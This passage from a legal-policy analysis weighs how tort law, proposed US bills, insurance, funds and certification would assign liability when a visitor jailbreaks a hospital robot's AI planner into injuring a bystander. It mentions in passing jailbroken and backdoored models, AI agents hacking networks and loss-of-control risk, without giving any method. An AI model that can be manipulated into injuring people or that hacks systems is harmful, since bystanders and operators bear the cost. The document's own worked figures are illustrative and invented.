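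Weil also argues that negligence law can't hold a developer liable if it took every available precaution and released a dangerous model anyway. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), holding that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's answer is convincing for a model that nobody should have released, but less so for a useful model that causes a few injuries despite good safeguards, where strict liability would make the biggest difference.

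### Companies that can't pay

A company can't lose more than it has, so liability doesn't deter harm beyond that amount. Ramakrishnan argues that this problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful.

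Another of Ramakrishnan's examples allows a more exact check. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns show the remaining risk multiplied by the public's loss and by the developer's maximum loss.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to the public | Expected loss to the developer if liable |
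|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for the public. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic one because it would cost the developer $60 million in total, against $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one. If a court would excuse a developer that adopted the advanced programme, a negligence rule leads to a better choice, because the developer would pay $50 million for that programme instead of facing the basic programme's $60 million total. But if only the comprehensive programme counts as reasonable care, the developer would rather risk the $60 million than spend $200 million.

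Ramakrishnan claims that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes. For a developer that cares only about its own money, the figures support this for the advanced programme but not for the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that no form of liability deals adequately with harm large enough to bankrupt a developer. Liability can also encourage recklessness, because a company facing a judgment it can't pay may gamble on a risky new product to save itself.

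A single $2 million injury is nowhere near that scale for a leading developer. But if a backdoor made 1% of the 500,000 robots each injure someone on the same day, damages would reach $10 billion. A small integrator with only $1 million to lose would have little financial reason to spend $1.5 million on guards for its fleet under either rule.

### Harm nobody can trace and weights nobody can recall

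If nobody can tell which model caused an injury, its developer won't pay under any rule that requires proof of causation. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a cyberattack by someone who downloaded a model's weights. The victims may never learn which model the attacker used, whereas a hosted model's logs could reveal it. Requiring proof of causation can therefore reward a developer for releasing the weights, which is riskier than hosting the model. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly offsets this, because a court might find it careless to release the weights without a good reason.

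Robots make tracing easier because an investigator can usually examine the robot after a collision. It gets harder if the attacker used a different model on a private computer to write the jailbreak, or if the robot kept no record of what its planner received.

Liability also gives developers less reason to fix released weights, because some integrators may never install the fixes. If only half the robots received the $0.6 million improvement, it would prevent $2.5 million of harm instead of $5 million. A developer that always pays 20% of the damages would then save $0.5 million, which is less than the improvement costs, so it wouldn't make it. It would make the same improvement to a hosted model, where it would save $1 million.

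Liability for released weights therefore has to influence the developer's behavior mostly before the release. That is a good reason to expect more testing beforehand, though a developer has less reason to test if it doubts anyone will trace an injury back to it.

### Benefits the developer doesn't capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for misuse is that it would make developers pay for all the harm their models enable, although they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose people use a model to learn programming, and one of them learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. The other users and their future employers gain a great deal, but the developer earns only its fee. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, it might make the model less useful for learning programming.

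One old answer from defenders of strict liability comes from *Powell v. Fall*, an English case from 1880, in which the judge said that a dangerous machine whose profits can't cover the damage it does "ought to be suppressed". In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) criticises courts for generally reserving strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. He argues that if an activity benefits outsiders, the government should subsidise it for those benefits while still holding those who carry it out strictly liable for harm. Weil also supports subsidies.

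Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the model answers a particular question. A well-funded developer would still lose money each time someone misused a piece of code, so it would still make the model refuse too often. To solve this, the government would have to subsidise particular capabilities in particular situations, which would take a lot of expertise.

This objection is strong for a chatbot that answers questions about medicine or programming. It is weaker for a delivery robot, because the hospital pays for the deliveries and gets most of the benefit. If the developer improved its model and paid for all the remaining harm, it could recover the cost of $5.6 million a year by adding $11.20 a year per robot to its fee. Hospitals would probably stop using robots over that increase only if the robots were worth little to them.

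The objection regains some force when the developer gives away the model's weights, because it then has no fee to raise. It also applies if the developer responds to robot injuries by making the model more cautious in every use, not just when it controls a robot.

### Whether liability discourages testing

A test that finds a danger can later help a victim prove that the developer knew about it. Ramakrishnan warns that this gives companies a reason not to test, particularly because knowingly ignoring a danger can lead to punitive damages. Bad publicity has a similar effect even without a lawsuit. The problem is serious for AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

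Whether a developer wants to know about a flaw depends partly on how much it would cost to fix. Suppose a test costs $0.1 million and the developer pays 10% of the $10 million in harm when careless. If it expects to find the $0.6 million improvement, it should test, because $0.7 million is less than $1.0 million. If halving the harm would instead cost $4 million, the improvement would still be worthwhile for the public, but the developer would rather pay the $1.0 million. If a test report also created a 10% chance of $20 million in punitive damages, knowing about the flaw would add $2 million to the developer's expected costs, so it would be better off financially not running the test.

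Some propose strict liability as a solution, since a victim wouldn't have to prove what the developer knew. Ramakrishnan considers it a partial solution at best. Evidence of knowledge would still increase punitive damages, and a company that has to pay for any harm it causes has even more reason to avoid producing evidence that it caused the harm.

Sharkey expects liability to reveal information rather than suppress it. Drug companies learn a good deal about a medicine from clinical trials, but new risks appear once far more people take it. The threat of lawsuits encourages companies to keep monitoring for them, and regulators can use the companies' findings to set better rules. Sharkey quotes the US Supreme Court's observation that state lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards".

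Both effects are plausible. Fear of lawsuits can stop a company from creating documents, and lawsuits can later reveal the documents that do exist. The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because drug companies must run trials before they can sell a drug. The United States has no equivalent approval process for a robot's planner, so a developer has more freedom to avoid looking for bad news.

### Evidence from other industries

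Vaccines provide some of the best-known evidence that liability can suppress useful products. Ramakrishnan cites research by Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reported that after Congress shielded vaccine makers from liability, research flourished, new vaccines reached the market and prices partly stabilised. Other changes in the industry may have contributed. Vaccines also protect people who never take them, so their makers capture an unusually small part of the benefit. That makes vaccines a better comparison for a widely shared medical chatbot than for a delivery robot. Congress also set up a programme that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault.

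However, Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found that private lawyers investigating cases had directly helped to start car recalls. This supports Sharkey's argument that lawsuits reveal safety information, although a recall alone doesn't show how many injuries it prevented.

Shavell noted in 2005 that car accidents accounted for about half of American tort litigation, but suggested that drivers might respond little to the threat of a lawsuit because they already fear injury and prosecution. Liability could affect a robot company's executives more, because they don't risk injury themselves when they leave out a safety guard.

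Damages may not be the strongest deterrent even for companies. Brian Fitzpatrick, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, reports that several studies found that reputational harm from litigation deters more effectively than the money lost. The risk of reputational harm would probably motivate an integrator whose name is on the robot, but it would do less to motivate a developer that most hospital visitors don't know is involved.

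This evidence gives reason to expect liability to change what robot companies do, but it doesn't show by how much. It doesn't directly support a figure like the 12% threshold, which depends entirely on the invented costs.

### How insurers treat AI and robots

The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, and some other countries were slow to allow it, partly out of concern that liability would lose its purpose if someone else paid for the accident. Shavell argues that insurance changes a company's incentives without eliminating them, and that the result depends on whether the insurer can observe precautions. If an insurer could confirm that an integrator had fitted a guard, the expected damages behind its premium would fall from $400 to $20 per robot. The integrator would then save $380 in premiums by buying a $150 guard. If the insurer couldn't check, it would charge everyone the same, and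 much of the incentive would disappear.

Insurers don't yet have the accident records to set such prices with confidence, and some have been trying to limit their exposure instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts policy wording for many insurers, made standard exclusions for generative AI available for American business liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI, and another applies to product liability policies. The exclusions are optional, and it is unclear how many insurers have added them to policies for robot companies.

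Verisk's definition covers trained models that create content or responses. A planner that writes out a robot's next steps seems to fit. An integrator whose robot uses a vision-language-action model could argue that motor commands are neither content nor responses, though "responses" is a broad word. An integrator should therefore check whether its policy's "bodily injury" coverage includes a collision caused by a jailbreak.

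An exclusion could encourage a wealthy developer to be more careful, because the developer would bear the loss itself. With a small integrator, the more likely result is that the bystander can't collect. Where courts reallocate unpaid shares, the developer and the hospital would then bear part of that loss.

Insurers can cover thousands of unrelated accidents because only a few happen at once. But because these robots share a model, one new jailbreak could affect all 500,000 in the same week. Specialised AI insurance doesn't necessarily cover this risk. Munich Re, for example, sells cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised, which is a different risk from injury to third parties.

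Abraham and Sharkey argue that the availability of insurance should inform decisions about how much liability is reasonable. Ramakrishnan worries that a general-purpose model has too many possible misuses for a developer to insure against them all. Both points support caution about making developers liable for every misuse. They are less persuasive for a model sold for hospital robots, where the likely injuries are much easier to list. Insurers may change their minds as they collect data, so an exclusion written in 2026 is weak evidence that a risk can never be insured. In the meantime, a law making insurance compulsory would achieve little if policies could exclude the injuries it was meant to cover.

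## Comparing proposals to change the liability rules

A new statute could fix two weaknesses of American law in the running case. Under several liability, the bystander goes without $1 million because the attacker has no money. The same rule can make the guard a bad investment for the integrator, whose 25% share of the damages comes to $100 per robot a year. The guard costs $150 and prevents $380 of harm, so it pays for itself only if the integrator expects to bear more than about 39.5% of the damages (150 ÷ 380). Reallocating the attacker's unpaid share would raise the integrator's portion to 50%, so the bystander would recover the missing $1 million and the guard would save the integrator more than it costs.

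The White House prefers existing liability law to new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think it would work better. Bessent wants AI's "creators" to be liable, but a hospital robot has at least two creators, so liability would still have to be divided between them. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers.

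None of the federal proposals below appears to have become law by early December 2026. Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems and classify those systems as products, including when built into other hardware. The developer in the base case would struggle to keep arguing that it supplied a service.

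Under section 101, the bystander could win by proving that the developer designed the model carelessly, gave inadequate warnings or broke an express promise about it. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defect that made the model unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". That wording covers many jailbreaks. But the bystander would still have to prove proximate cause, so the developer could argue that the visitor's attack was a superseding cause.

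The bill defines "design" to include the choice of training data, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the model. This largely answers the objection that developers discover a model's weights rather than design them. A plaintiff claiming careless design would have to show a reasonable alternative design, unless the existing one was manifestly unreasonable. The bill is less clear about whether a strict liability claim would also require this, because the provision refers to careless design but uses the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" from the strict liability rule.

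The bill has no rule for component suppliers, so the integrator's position is uncertain. Under the bill, a company that designs or codes an AI system is a developer, and one that uses or operates a system for itself or others is a deployer. The integrator wrote the software that connects the model to the robot. It would be a developer, and fully exposed to liability, if a court treated that software as part of a larger AI system, but a deployer if the court treated the model alone as the system.

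The difference is large because deployers have few duties. A deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Section 302 requires the court to dismiss any other deployer when the developer is in the case and can pay. An integrator that left out the guard could therefore escape the federal claim while the developer remained a defendant. The bystander could probably still sue the integrator under state law, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict and lets states offer stronger protection.

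The hospital would normally be a deployer. The bill doesn't make deployers liable for ordinary carelessness, so in variant C state law would still govern a claim that the hospital negligently switched off the guard. The visitor might count as a deployer who intentionally misused the model, but that would add little to a battery claim and wouldn't produce any money.

If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, section 302 lets the bystander hold a deployer liable instead. This would help the bystander in variant A if the weights came from a foreign company with no American assets. It could also leave a small clinic paying for a flaw in a model it had never heard of. The clinic could seek repayment, but it probably wouldn't get it from a developer that is insolvent or out of reach.

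There is no similar rule for an attacker who can't pay. When a developer and a deployer have both contributed to the harm, each may be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". That limit is hard to reconcile with joint and several liability, which normally extends beyond a party's own portion. If each party owes only its own portion, the bystander would still be $1 million short.

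Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The Senate Judiciary Committee replies in its *One Pager AI LEAD Act* that companies could keep innovating and would have a reason to build safer systems. The reply is fairly persuasive for a hospital robot, because buyers can pay for its accidents through the purchase price. But it doesn't address the odd dismissal rule, which could remove the integrator's incentive under the federal law to fit a guard.

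The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that the bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over an earlier injury, which could be unfair to companies that had no chance to adjust. Congress could easily fix this by limiting the bill to injuries that occur after enactment. The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists two more cosponsors, Peter Welch and Angus King, who joined in March 2026, but no recorded votes.

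### The autumn proposals on AI agents

Hawley's newer bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is about hacking. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it. The fullest description comes from a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, in two ways:

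- **Operators** would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- **Developers** would face both if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The bill would change almost nothing in the base case, because the robot hit someone without breaking into a computer. It also isn't clear that the visitor hacked the robot, since the robot took orders from anyone who spoke to it. The bill would matter more if someone sent an AI agent into the hospital's network to take over the robots. The agent's developer could then be liable even though it had no connection with the robots or their planner.

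At a Senate hearing on September 30, Republicans including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Hawley replied that agents are products and that whoever makes one recklessly should pay for the damage. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, argued that legislation is needed because existing hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human criminals. He also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

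A House draft comes closer to doing that. On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

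A hospital visitor is the kind of third party who could benefit from the rule. The visitor could collect from the developer without showing that the model was defective or that the developer was careless, but only if a court accepted that a robot's planner is an agent and that the rule applies even when the planner was obeying an attacker.

A developer that had to pay for every injury, including those the integrator could have prevented more cheaply, could use its contracts to encourage integrators to fit guards. Each guard would save the developer $380 a year, so it could offer integrators a $200 discount for fitting a $150 guard and still save money. It would need a way to check that the guard was running, perhaps by requiring a signed decision from the guard before the robot's next request. A developer that had released its weights couldn't make such a deal with integrators it didn't know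 about.

### A federal duty of care and the override of state law

John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a Senate bill on the most advanced AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on its terms. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also pre-empt, or override, state AI laws.

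The senators had published no text by mid-September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported two weeks later that the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress. That session is now under way.

The new duty probably wouldn't help the bystander, because one injured hospital visitor isn't a catastrophe. The override could seriously weaken the bystander's case, depending on its wording. If it covered only statutes written for AI, it might displace California's AB 316 but would leave ordinary product liability and negligence law in place. If it also covered court claims over how a developer trained its model, the bystander could lose the claim against the developer without gaining a federal one. With the earlier division of fault, that would cost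 the bystander $200,000 under several liability, and much more in any state if the integrator and the hospital couldn't pay.

Other drafts deal with state law differently:

- **Trump America AI Act.** This discussion draft would make developers and deployers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that it would override certain state AI rules but let states enact stronger protections. Its savings clause, a provision listing what survives, may leave a lot of room for general state law. The bystander could gain a federal duty without losing much.
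- **Great American AI Act.** Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan released this draft in June. As described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Samp, Tobey and colleagues, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, list its duties for the developers of the most advanced models, which include incident reporting and audits by outside firms. An audit that had warned about jailbroken robots would be useful evidence for the bystander.

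Supporters of an override argue that companies can't follow dozens of different state rules on how to build one model. To address that concern, a model statute by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, would set national rules for developers while preserving state common law and state authority over how people use AI. This division seems sensible for robots, but the two areas overlap. If a state jury finds a model defective because its refusals were weak, it has in effect set a rule about training. A statute that preserves common law should therefore say that it also preserves design claims against developers.

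### The American Law Institute's principles

The American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI could influence courts without a vote in Congress. Mark Geistfeld, whose tort-warranty account was discussed earlier in connection with malfunctions, leads the drafting as the project's reporter. The project began in 2024, and the institute usually takes several years to finish such work.

The finished principles would not be binding until a court or legislature adopted them, so for now they don't affect the running case. They could eventually explain how the component rule applies to a model, which the federal bills mostly don't do. For example, they could say whether supplying computing power counts as substantial participation, which *Garcia* left unclear.

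Critics can fairly object that this approach is slow and that voters did not choose the drafters. But courts could still reject anything they found unpersuasive, and several have relied on the institute's existing rule for component suppliers. State judges will have to decide robot cases whether or not Congress acts, and they have very little guidance.

### Weil's proposal for harms that could have been worse

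Law professor Gabriel Weil wants developers to bear the cost of risks too large for any company to pay for. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Weil has argued in academic work since 2024 that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable. Weil would also allow punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of disaster, even if nobody was malicious or reckless.

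The reasoning is that a bankrupt company can't pay for a catastrophe afterwards, so courts should charge for the risk beforehand, through the accidents that the company can pay for. A simple version of the calculation is

punitive damages per accident = P × U ÷ N

where P is the yearly chance of the disaster, U is the part of its cost that the developer couldn't pay, and N is the expected number of smaller accidents a year.

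Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of the $10 billion disaster described earlier, in which a mass attack makes 1% of the robots injure someone. If the developer could pay only $2 billion, the unpaid $8 billion would represent an expected loss of $80 million a year. Spreading that loss over 100 ordinary injuries would add $800,000 to each $2 million award. This could give the developer a strong incentive to make the model safer, since an improvement that cut the annual risk of disaster from 1% to 0.99% would save it $800,000 a year, more than the $0.6 million that better training costs.

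The punitive awards become much harder to defend as ordinary accidents get rarer. With guards on every robot, only five people a year would be hurt. If the guards did not reduce the risk of a mass attack, each award would have to include $16 million in punitive damages, eight times the compensation. If better training were added and that risk stayed the same, the punitive damages would have to be $32 million, 16 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy the Constitution. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit.

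A legislature might avoid those limits by charging developers a fee for the risk instead of awarding the money to one victim. Someone would still have to estimate the 1% figure, and the fee would be a tenth as large if the figure were 0.1%. Weil's approach is better suited to a weakness that could affect every robot at once than to a badly placed microphone in one integrator's design. Strict liability would probably matter more to the bystander than punitive damages, because the bystander would not have to prove fault.

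### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

The AI LEAD Act would not require anyone to buy insurance. Arizona requires it for delivery robots, but its $100,000 minimum is far too low to cover the bystander's injury.

Raising the insurance minimum to $2 million wouldn't be enough in a state with several liability, because ordinary liability insurance covers only what the integrator owes. The bystander still wouldn't recover the attacker's half of the damages, and a guard would reduce the expected claims against the integrator by only $95 per robot a year. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is a better model. When an insured self-driving car causes an accident, the insurer pays the victim and then claims against whoever was responsible.

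Under a similar law for robots, the insurer would pay the bystander quickly and be left to dispute liability for jailbreaks with the developer. The premium would reflect the full cost of each injury instead of just the integrator's share, so the integrator would have a good reason to buy the guard. The developer would have a reason to improve its model only if the insurer could recover money from the developer, so the law would still need a workable rule on the liability of component suppliers.

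Insurers worry that one jailbreak could affect every robot at once. The American system for insuring nuclear reactors offers a partial solution. Reactor operators buy private insurance, and after a very large accident they all contribute to a second layer of cover. Integrators that share a model could do the same. Any insurance mandate should also forbid policies from excluding harm caused by manipulated AI.

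A compensation fund could instead pay whatever the attacker can't. One precedent is the federal vaccine programme, which is funded by a tax on each dose. In the running case, the attackers' unpaid half comes to $100 million a year, or $200 per robot. If every robot had a guard, that would fall to $5 million, or $10 per robot.

How the fund charges for robots matters as much as how much it raises. With a flat levy, fitting a $150 guard would save an integrator under several liability only about $95 a year, so it would have little reason to fit one. If the levy were $200 without a guard and $10 with one, the integrator would save $285, more than the guard's price. The usual objection that funds let careless companies off therefore holds for flat levies but is weaker for levies that vary with risk. A fund could also sue a company that had been especially careless. Most victims of attackers can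 already apply to a state crime victims' fund, but those funds typically pay far less than $2 million.

### Safe harbours for developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act would create a safe harbour, shielding AI developers from many civil suits if they met certain disclosure requirements, according to NBC News Clone's unofficial copy of an NBC story. The bill is aimed at professionals such as doctors and lawyers who use AI in their work. It would probably not cover a robot carrying supplies, although a developer might argue that it covers one delivering medicines.

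A broader version could protect developers that pass an independent safety certification. Their incentive to improve safety would depend almost entirely on the conditions for protection. The developer in the earlier example always pays 10% of the harm, so it refuses to spend $0.6 million on better training. It would spend that money if the training earned it full protection, because it would avoid $1.0 million in damages. But if it could get the same protection by publishing a document that cost $50,000, it would do that instead of improving the model.

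Full immunity for the developer could reduce the bystander's recovery by $200,000 under several liability. In a state that reallocates unpaid shares, the other companies might have to pay more. A rebuttable presumption that the developer is not liable, like the one Texas uses for products that meet federal safety standards, would be a reasonable compromise. The bystander could still win by showing that the certifier never tested the model in a robot, or that the developer learned of a serious attack after the test.

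### Logs and robot certification

Mandatory logs would help courts determine who is liable, but they wouldn't change the liability rules themselves. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI research group Apollo Research, recommended preserving agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before acting. For robots, a logging rule should also cover the other records an investigator needs, such as guard decisions and motor commands.

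Better evidence can be worth its cost. In the earlier example, the developer improved its model only if courts could distinguish careful developers from careless ones fairly well. If courts needed logs to do this, keeping them would lead the developer to spend $0.6 million and prevent $5 million of harm. The $4.4 million difference would justify spending up to $8.80 per robot a year on logs, not counting any help they gave the bystander.

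Hospitals will worry about recordings of patients, so a robot could keep detailed footage only for the minutes around a collision and delete the rest, as crash recorders in cars do with their data. The law would also need a penalty for companies that kept no logs, and a presumption of defect like the one in EU law would suffice.

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards and best practices for securing AI agents. A voluntary standard wouldn't make anyone liable, but an integrator that ignored one might have to justify that decision in court.

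Independent certification of robots would give hospitals something more specific to rely on. Certifiers could test a whole robot, with its cart, microphone and guard, rather than a model whose eventual use nobody knows. Resistance to manipulation is hard to certify, though. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, a certifier would need to try about 300 attacks and see none succeed, and it would still learn little about a new kind of jailbreak. The developer might also replace the hosted model soon after the tests, and the results might not hold for the new one.

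Certifiers can partly address this problem by focusing on force and speed limits enforced below the planner. A model update can't change those limits, so the certificate would stay meaningful for longer. Certifiers could also repeat the attack tests after major updates. This certification mainly gives the integrator a reason to act, since the developer could still sell a model that was easy to jailbreak.

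### Testing before release

The government could also test models before companies release them. A bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of incidents such as loss of control, Roll Call reports. The stalled Senate draft would go further because it includes the power to block releases. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee also proposed a framework for catastrophic risks on the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

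The main argument for testing models is that it can prevent harm that nobody could pay for afterwards. Such a test is better suited to a model with a backdoor that could trigger thousands of robots than to one that occasionally obeys a visitor it shouldn't. Opponents argue that delays would help China. They also have a point about expertise, because a government laboratory couldn't predict what a model would do in a hospital without knowing how 50 integrators used it. Limiting the tests to severe risks would answer some of these objections, but would leave the bystander's injury to tort law.

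### How the proposals compare

The table applies each proposal to the base case in a state with several liability. It assumes that other state law stays the same except where the proposal changes it. Of the federal proposals, only the AI LEAD Act has an express rule that clearly covers foreseeable misuse of a robot's planner. The bill still leaves questions about component suppliers and superseding cause to the courts.

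| Proposal | Who pays the bystander | Does the bystander get the attacker's share? | Does the developer gain a reason to take precautions? | Does the integrator? | Express rule on component suppliers or manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, and sometimes a deployer | Unclear | Yes | Little, if it is only a deployer | Foreseeable misuse only |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | No change | No | Against hacking only | Against hacking only | Hacking by agents only |
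| CLAIM Act draft | Developer, if the draft covers a manipulated planner | Possibly | Yes | Through the developer's contracts | Unclear |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | No change, unless it overrides state claims | No | For catastrophic risks | No | Unclear |
| American Law Institute principles | Whoever courts decide | Depends on the courts | Possibly | Possibly | Could cover both |
| Weil's proposal | Developer | Probably | Yes, especially for large risks | Little directly | Courts would have to decide |
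| Insurance that pays victims first | Insurer, which then claims from the companies | Yes, up to the policy limit | If the insurer can claim from it | Yes, if premiums reflect the guard | Needs a ban on exclusions for manipulation |
| Compensation fund | The companies, plus the fund | Yes | If its levy reflects risk | If its levy reflects risk | Depends on the fund's rules |
| Safe harbour for certified developers | Integrator and hospital | No | If certification is demanding | Little | Depends on the conditions |
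| Mandatory logs | No change | No | Yes, through better evidence | Yes, through better evidence | No, but logs help prove manipulation |
| Robot certification | No change | No | Little | Yes | Can require attack tests |
| Testing before release | No change | No | Yes, for severe risks | Little | Can require attack tests |

Some of these measures work much better together. An insurer that compensates the bystander up front needs logs to recover the money from the responsible company, and a fund can't charge less for guarded robots unless someone certifies that the guards work. States can adopt these measures without waiting for Congress, since they already set most of the rules on insurance, fault and damages.
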